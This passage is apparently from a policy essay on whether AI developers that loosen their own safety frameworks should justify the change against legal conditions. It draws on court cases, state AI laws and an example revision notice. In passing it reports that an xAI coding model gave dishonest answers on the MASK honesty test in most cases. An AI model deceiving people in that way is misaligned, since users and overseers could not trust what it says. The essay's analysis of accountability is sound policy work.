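Fareham's council did not want to pay its builders more, and Britain did not want to lose its fishing grounds, so each had a reason to contest its counterparty's claim of changed circumstances. A developer that revises its own safety framework has no such opponent, and no judge decides whether it has met the seven conditions. There is still an argument for expecting the developer to meet them.

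### The argument in premises

1. Other people rely on safety frameworks.
2. A developer that judges its own excuse will tend to favour itself.
3. The legal conditions separate real excuses from convenient ones.
4. So a developer that loosens its framework because of changed circumstances should show that it meets the conditions.

Few individuals could prove in court that they relied on a framework, but lawmakers have clearly relied on developers having them. In California's Senate Bill 53, the legislature found that developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law leaves most of a framework's content to the developers, so it works only if they keep that content serious. Anthropic's staff planned around its policy too. According to Karnofsky, protecting its models against jailbreaks (prompts designed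 to get round safeguards) needed work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. This reliance is enough for the argument, which doesn't require anyone to win damages.

There is direct evidence that developers favour themselves when they interpret their own commitments. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases collected by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. The company replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model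 that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

A watchdog looks for failures, so these cases do not show how often developers excuse themselves. Some developers have decided against their own interest. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards when it could not tell whether they were needed, and OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. But outsiders often cannot tell an honest judgement from a biased one, which is reason enough to ask for more than the developer's word.

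The claim that the conditions separate real excuses from convenient ones is the weakest of the three. The conditions gave different results for the four times Google, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their commitments, but nobody has an independent record of which changes were sincere. They can reject a sincere developer that foresaw a problem, made the promise anyway and now sees that the promise was unwise. A clever developer can also describe an ordinary event so narrowly that it sounds unforeseeable, as Marcus Smith warned in *Canary Wharf*. The conditions do reliably force a developer to name an event, a date and an assumption, which other people can check.

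The argument therefore supports requiring developers to address the conditions publicly, but not banning a developer that fails one from ever changing its policy.

### If rapid change is always foreseeable

Everyone who works on AI expects rapid change. A developer that made a pledge in 2024 knew that models would improve, rivals would catch up and tests would go out of date. If all of that counts as foreseen, no developer could qualify for release from its pledge.

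This is a good objection to relying on competition, which every developer expected. It is less convincing for other events, because English courts treat foreseeability as a matter of degree. Suppose safeguard Y scans stored conversations for signs of weapons research, and a privacy ruling then forbids the developer to store them. The developer expected AI to advance quickly, but that gave it no reason to expect the ruling.

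Developers could make the question easier by publishing their assumptions with the framework. A dated list might state that the company expects rivals to reach threshold X within two years, expects Y to take one year, and assumes that its biology tests will still be informative at X. The company could not later claim to be surprised by something it had listed as expected, and nobody would have to guess what it had assumed. Because a company might leave awkward possibilities off the list to keep its options open, omitting an obvious danger should count against it.

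Even with such a list, few developers would qualify, just as the International Court of Justice has not yet released any state from a treaty under Article 62. A developer that does not qualify can still revise its framework openly for another reason.

### If strict conditions lead to smaller promises

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment is worse. He thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, but that policy changes in general should not be hard. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonourable. He helped design these policies, so his statement is good evidence that strictness about revisions can lead to less ambitious commitments.

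Karnofsky also thinks a rigid rule can do harm while it is in force. To meet its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic put a great deal of work into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected ordinary security as a result. Employees who think a requirement is unreasonable may also satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

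Anthropic's narrowing of its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 prompted an exchange about what these policies are for. In his ongoing thread, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2024) objected that a company should not quietly lower a standard at the last minute in order to meet it. According to Greenblatt, the company argued that theft of the model contributes little to the risk of amateurs making weapons, and that the risks from a model able to automate junior research do not depend on theft. The notice on Anthropic's policy page does not give this justification, which in effect claims that the old standard was broader than necessary. Greenblatt disagreed because a stolen model could spread widely or help less careful developers catch up. He also found no explanation of the timing.

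Owen Cotton-Barratt, another contributor to the thread, argued that a late change can be honest, because a company may understand a risk better as the decision approaches and reasonably conclude that a lower standard is enough. He thought that voluntary policies are valuable because they show how a company currently weighs the trade-offs, and that people overestimate the assurance they provide. Greenblatt replied that much of their value comes from letting people comment in advance and press for something better, which nobody has time to do if a company changes the policy just before applying it. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic, and suggested that a policy should explain how the company will update it and set a period for public comment, even a short one.

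The conditions are compatible with most of what these three want, since a developer could still tighten a commitment or correct a mistake. Anthropic already applies a modest version of the idea to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It may change the roadmap's goals, but it has committed to trying not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to carry it out. This rules out one bad reason for changing a goal while still allowing changes for other reasons, and Anthropic has continued to publish its goals.

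Karnofsky's worry that developers will promise less is harder to answer. A developer that knows it will have to justify every retreat may well do so, and some of the lost promises would have been useful. Exit clauses partly solve this problem, as they do for treaties. Critics also need to help, because developers gain nothing by explaining themselves if a well-supported correction is condemned as loudly as a commitment deleted for convenience.

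### If the developer judges its own plea

A developer can announce that it has met all seven conditions, and nobody has the authority to overrule it. On this view, the conditions only help the developer justify what it already wanted to do.

An international court has reviewed a decision of this kind. Djibouti asked France for the file of a French investigation into the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge, in Djibouti in 1995. A 1986 treaty allowed France to refuse if it considered that handing over the file might harm its essential interests, and France refused. In *Djibouti v France* (2008), the International Court of Justice accepted that the treaty gave France very wide discretion. But France still had to use that discretion in good faith, and the treaty required it to give reasons. The Court found that France had broken the treaty by not explaining its refusal.

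A party can judge its own interests and still owe an explanation that others can test. That explanation limits what the party can do next. If a developer writes that a rival's model has no filters, anyone with access to that model can check, and the developer cannot easily keep using the same excuse after the rival adds some. Publishing reasons also helps opponents respond even when they have no power to decide the matter, as it helped the other members of the landmine treaty answer Ukraine.

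This answers only part of the objection, because Djibouti could go to court. Publishing reasons may embarrass a developer, but the prospect of embarrassment did not stop Ukraine. For the conditions to constrain a company that is willing to accept criticism, someone outside management must be able to refuse permission to revise the commitment.

### If the old rule harms the public

The party that benefits from a contractual promise can agree to waive it, but the public can't do that for a safety framework. Holding a developer to a pledge that has become harmful may hurt the people it was meant to protect. Suppose the model that the example pledge keeps off the market could help laboratories design vaccines during an epidemic. Everyone might be safer if vetted laboratories had it, even though Y is unfinished.

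Charity law deals with a similar difficulty. Someone leaves money to the public for a particular purpose, and a century later spending it on that purpose no longer makes good use of it. The donor is dead, and the public cannot consent to a change. In England, the Charity Commission or a court can then apply the money to a similar purpose under a doctrine called *cy-près*, considering both the spirit of the original gift and present social and economic conditions. The trustees usually cannot make such a change without outside approval, even though they know the charity best.

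The same approach would let a developer depart from an outdated rule to serve the rule's purpose. In the vaccine example, it could propose supplying a few laboratories and keep the pledge for everyone else. The objection therefore supports narrow exceptions, which the conditions already allow. It gives much less support to letting the developer decide alone, because a company that wants to sell a model can usually find some public benefit in doing so. Someone who does not profit from the sale should weigh the benefit against the added danger.

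### Who could stand in for the court

A substitute for a court would need to see the evidence, hear the other side and be able to reject a revision before the developer acts on it. None of the existing candidates can do all three.

A company's board can see all of the company's information and can refuse an amendment. But directors answer mainly to the company and its shareholders, and they rarely hear from outsiders who would object. The boards of Anthropic and Magic had to approve changes to their frameworks, but approval alone shows only that the directors agreed with management. A board would be more useful if it had to publish its own answers to the seven questions, including any dissent.

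Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from management. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it the power to request outside review of the company's Risk Reports and formalised a requirement to brief it regularly. The Trust also approves the reviewers, so it has a way to obtain independent evidence. However, these powers concern reports about risk and do not allow the Trust to veto a change in the policy.

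The Trust's strongest power is its right to appoint directors. In 2025 Obsolete questioned whether the Trust was using that right on schedule. Anthropic's lawyers had told *TIME* that the Trust would choose three of five directors by November 2024, but the company's website still listed only four directors. Outsiders could put more weight on the Trust's judgement if Anthropic needed its consent to loosen any safety commitment and the Trust had to publish its reasons.

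Outside reviewers can be more independent still, but Karnofsky explains why they are hard to find. Many of Anthropic's employees have friends in the small field of AI safety, and some may become major donors to the non-profits that would do the reviewing. Government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on a single company. Reviewers also handle secrets, so the company may be unable to publicly rebut an unreasonable conclusion. These are good reasons to choose reviewers carefully and define their task narrowly. A reviewer could check particular facts in a revision notice, such as whether a rival's model really lacks filters, and confirm that the interim safeguards work, without having to decide whether the whole policy is wise.

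Regulators are the only candidates that can compel a developer to hand over evidence or pay a fine. Their power over a revision depends on the wording of a few recent laws.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". The law also does not define "justification", so a developer could comply by writing that it changed a safeguard because the old one cost too much.

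The 30 days appear to run from the change, so a developer could loosen its framework, deploy a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. By contrast, Article 65 of the Vienna Convention normally requires a state to give notice and wait three months before it acts. California's law also lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

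The law does prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer justified a revision by falsely claiming that a rival had deployed without safeguards, the Attorney General alone could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain safety employees who report violations to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. An employee who knows that the stated reason for a revision is untrue might therefore help expose it, as a hostile witness would in court.

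The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats California's duty to publish a justification within 30 days and its ban on misleading statements. The maximum penalty is higher, at $3 million for repeated violations, and the Act expressly creates no private right to sue. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, including further requirements to publish safety information. It could perhaps require a justification to cover details such as the event, the original assumption and the date when the old duty returns, but this would not let it reject a poor reason.

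The EU relies on a voluntary code. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories must keep a safety framework up to date. With each update, they must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, within five business days. Updates are due every year or whenever something material changes, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. Companies can instead show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing these rules.

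The Code has no test for the reason behind a change either, but it comes closest to a standard for the result. Signatories undertake to keep the systemic risks from their models acceptable, so a developer with a very good reason for changing its framework could still breach the Code if the new one left those risks too high. The developer sets the criteria for what is acceptable, but the AI Office can question them. The Code's list of risks has already affected what companies cover. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its May 2026 document on compliance with the Code and the Californian law includes "harmful manipulation". The two risks are not identical, so this restores only part of what OpenAI had removed.

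Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier AI models. The duties to publish a framework and undergo audits do not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026) lists a duty to publish material changes within 30 days but does not mention a duty to give reasons for them. Illinois modelled much of its act on the other two state laws, so developers will probably have to justify changes there too.

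An earlier draft of California's Senate Bill 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030 to check whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The enacted law does not require these audits. They would not have caught a developer that deleted a commitment, because the developer would still comply with the commitments that remained.

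| Law | What a developer provides after a change | Deadline | Test of the reason | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | New framework and a justification, both public | 30 days | None, but it must not be misleading | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | 30 days | None, but it must not be misleading | Attorney General, and an office that can write rules |
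| EU Code of Practice (optional) | New framework and a changelog saying how and why, to the AI Office | Five business days | None, but the remaining risk must be acceptable | European Commission |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework duties from January 2028) | New framework, public | 30 days | None in Carahsoft's summary | Yearly independent audit |

All these duties apply to the framework that a developer uses to comply with the law, which may not be the one the public knows. Gallagher reports that shortly before the Californian law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. So when the company dropped its pause commitment from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it probably had no legal duty to justify the change, although it did publish its reasons. But the statute defines a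 framework broadly enough to include both documents, so the Attorney General could argue that the duty also covered the older policy.

A developer that wanted to bind itself could use the same law. The law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer will update it, including any criteria that trigger an update. The developer could write in the framework that it will loosen a commitment only after publishing a notice, inviting comments and getting a reviewer's consent. Skipping those steps would then be a violation, because the law penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The developer could still delete the procedure, but it would have to complete the same steps to do so.

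Gallagher would go further and have someone other than the companies write the standards. In American accounting, a private board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar body for AI could decide what a revision notice must contain. No such body exists, and Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal rules on safety frameworks.

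### A revision notice for the example pledge

A short notice is enough to question the developer that made the example pledge on every condition. Suppose a rival, Developer R, deploys without safeguard Y. The notice covers the case where R has also published its model for anyone to copy, which is the version of these facts most favourable to the pledging developer.

> On 3 March, Developer R published a model above threshold X with no equivalent of safeguard Y. Anyone can copy it and nobody can recall it. Two outside laboratories have confirmed this. We made our pledge to help keep this kind of biological assistance out of everyone's reach, and we said in a note published with it that we assumed no freely copied model would offer such assistance before Y was ready. We accepted the risk that rivals would deploy without Y through online services, which they can withdraw, but not the risk of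 a published model, because no published model was then close to X and every developer near X kept its models on its own servers. We are not citing lost customers as a reason for this change. We propose to suspend the pledge for one model, M, and only for vetted users of our online service. The pledge still applies to all our other models. We will not publish M for copying, and we will block any dangerous biological help that R's model cannot give. We will run the finished parts of Y, check every user's identity, and keep staff on duty who can shut off access within an hour. An independent laboratory has full access to M and its own copy of R's model, and it will publish its findings. We will not deploy M unless the laboratory concludes that M, under these limits, adds no significant danger. We will keep the pledge in full for the next 60 days, publish the objections we receive, and answer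 them before the laboratory decides. The suspension ends after six months, when Y is ready, or when the laboratory withdraws its approval, whichever comes first. We cannot extend it without a new notice.

The notice requires the developer to keep its promise while others respond, as the hardship rules do during renegotiation. It also avoids the problem that OpenAI's clause on rivals depends on a comparison outsiders usually cannot make. R has published its model, so the reviewer can test both models.

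The paragraph on assumed risk is the weakest. Some companies publish their models as a matter of policy, so a critic could say that a dangerous release was bound to happen and that the developer should have written an exit clause. An English judge might well agree. The note published with the pledge helps because it shows that the developer did not invent its assumption afterwards, but it also shows that the developer had thought about such a release. The developer would do better to ask for an adjustment on the German model. It could argue that the public would have accepted limited access once waiting no longer kept the information from anyone, as long as the reviewer found no significant added danger.

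If R had only opened an online service, the developer could not honestly publish this notice, because it had expected that event and R could still withdraw its model or add filters. The developer could instead publish a notice saying that it now considers the pledge too burdensome, and readers would know what kind of decision it had made.
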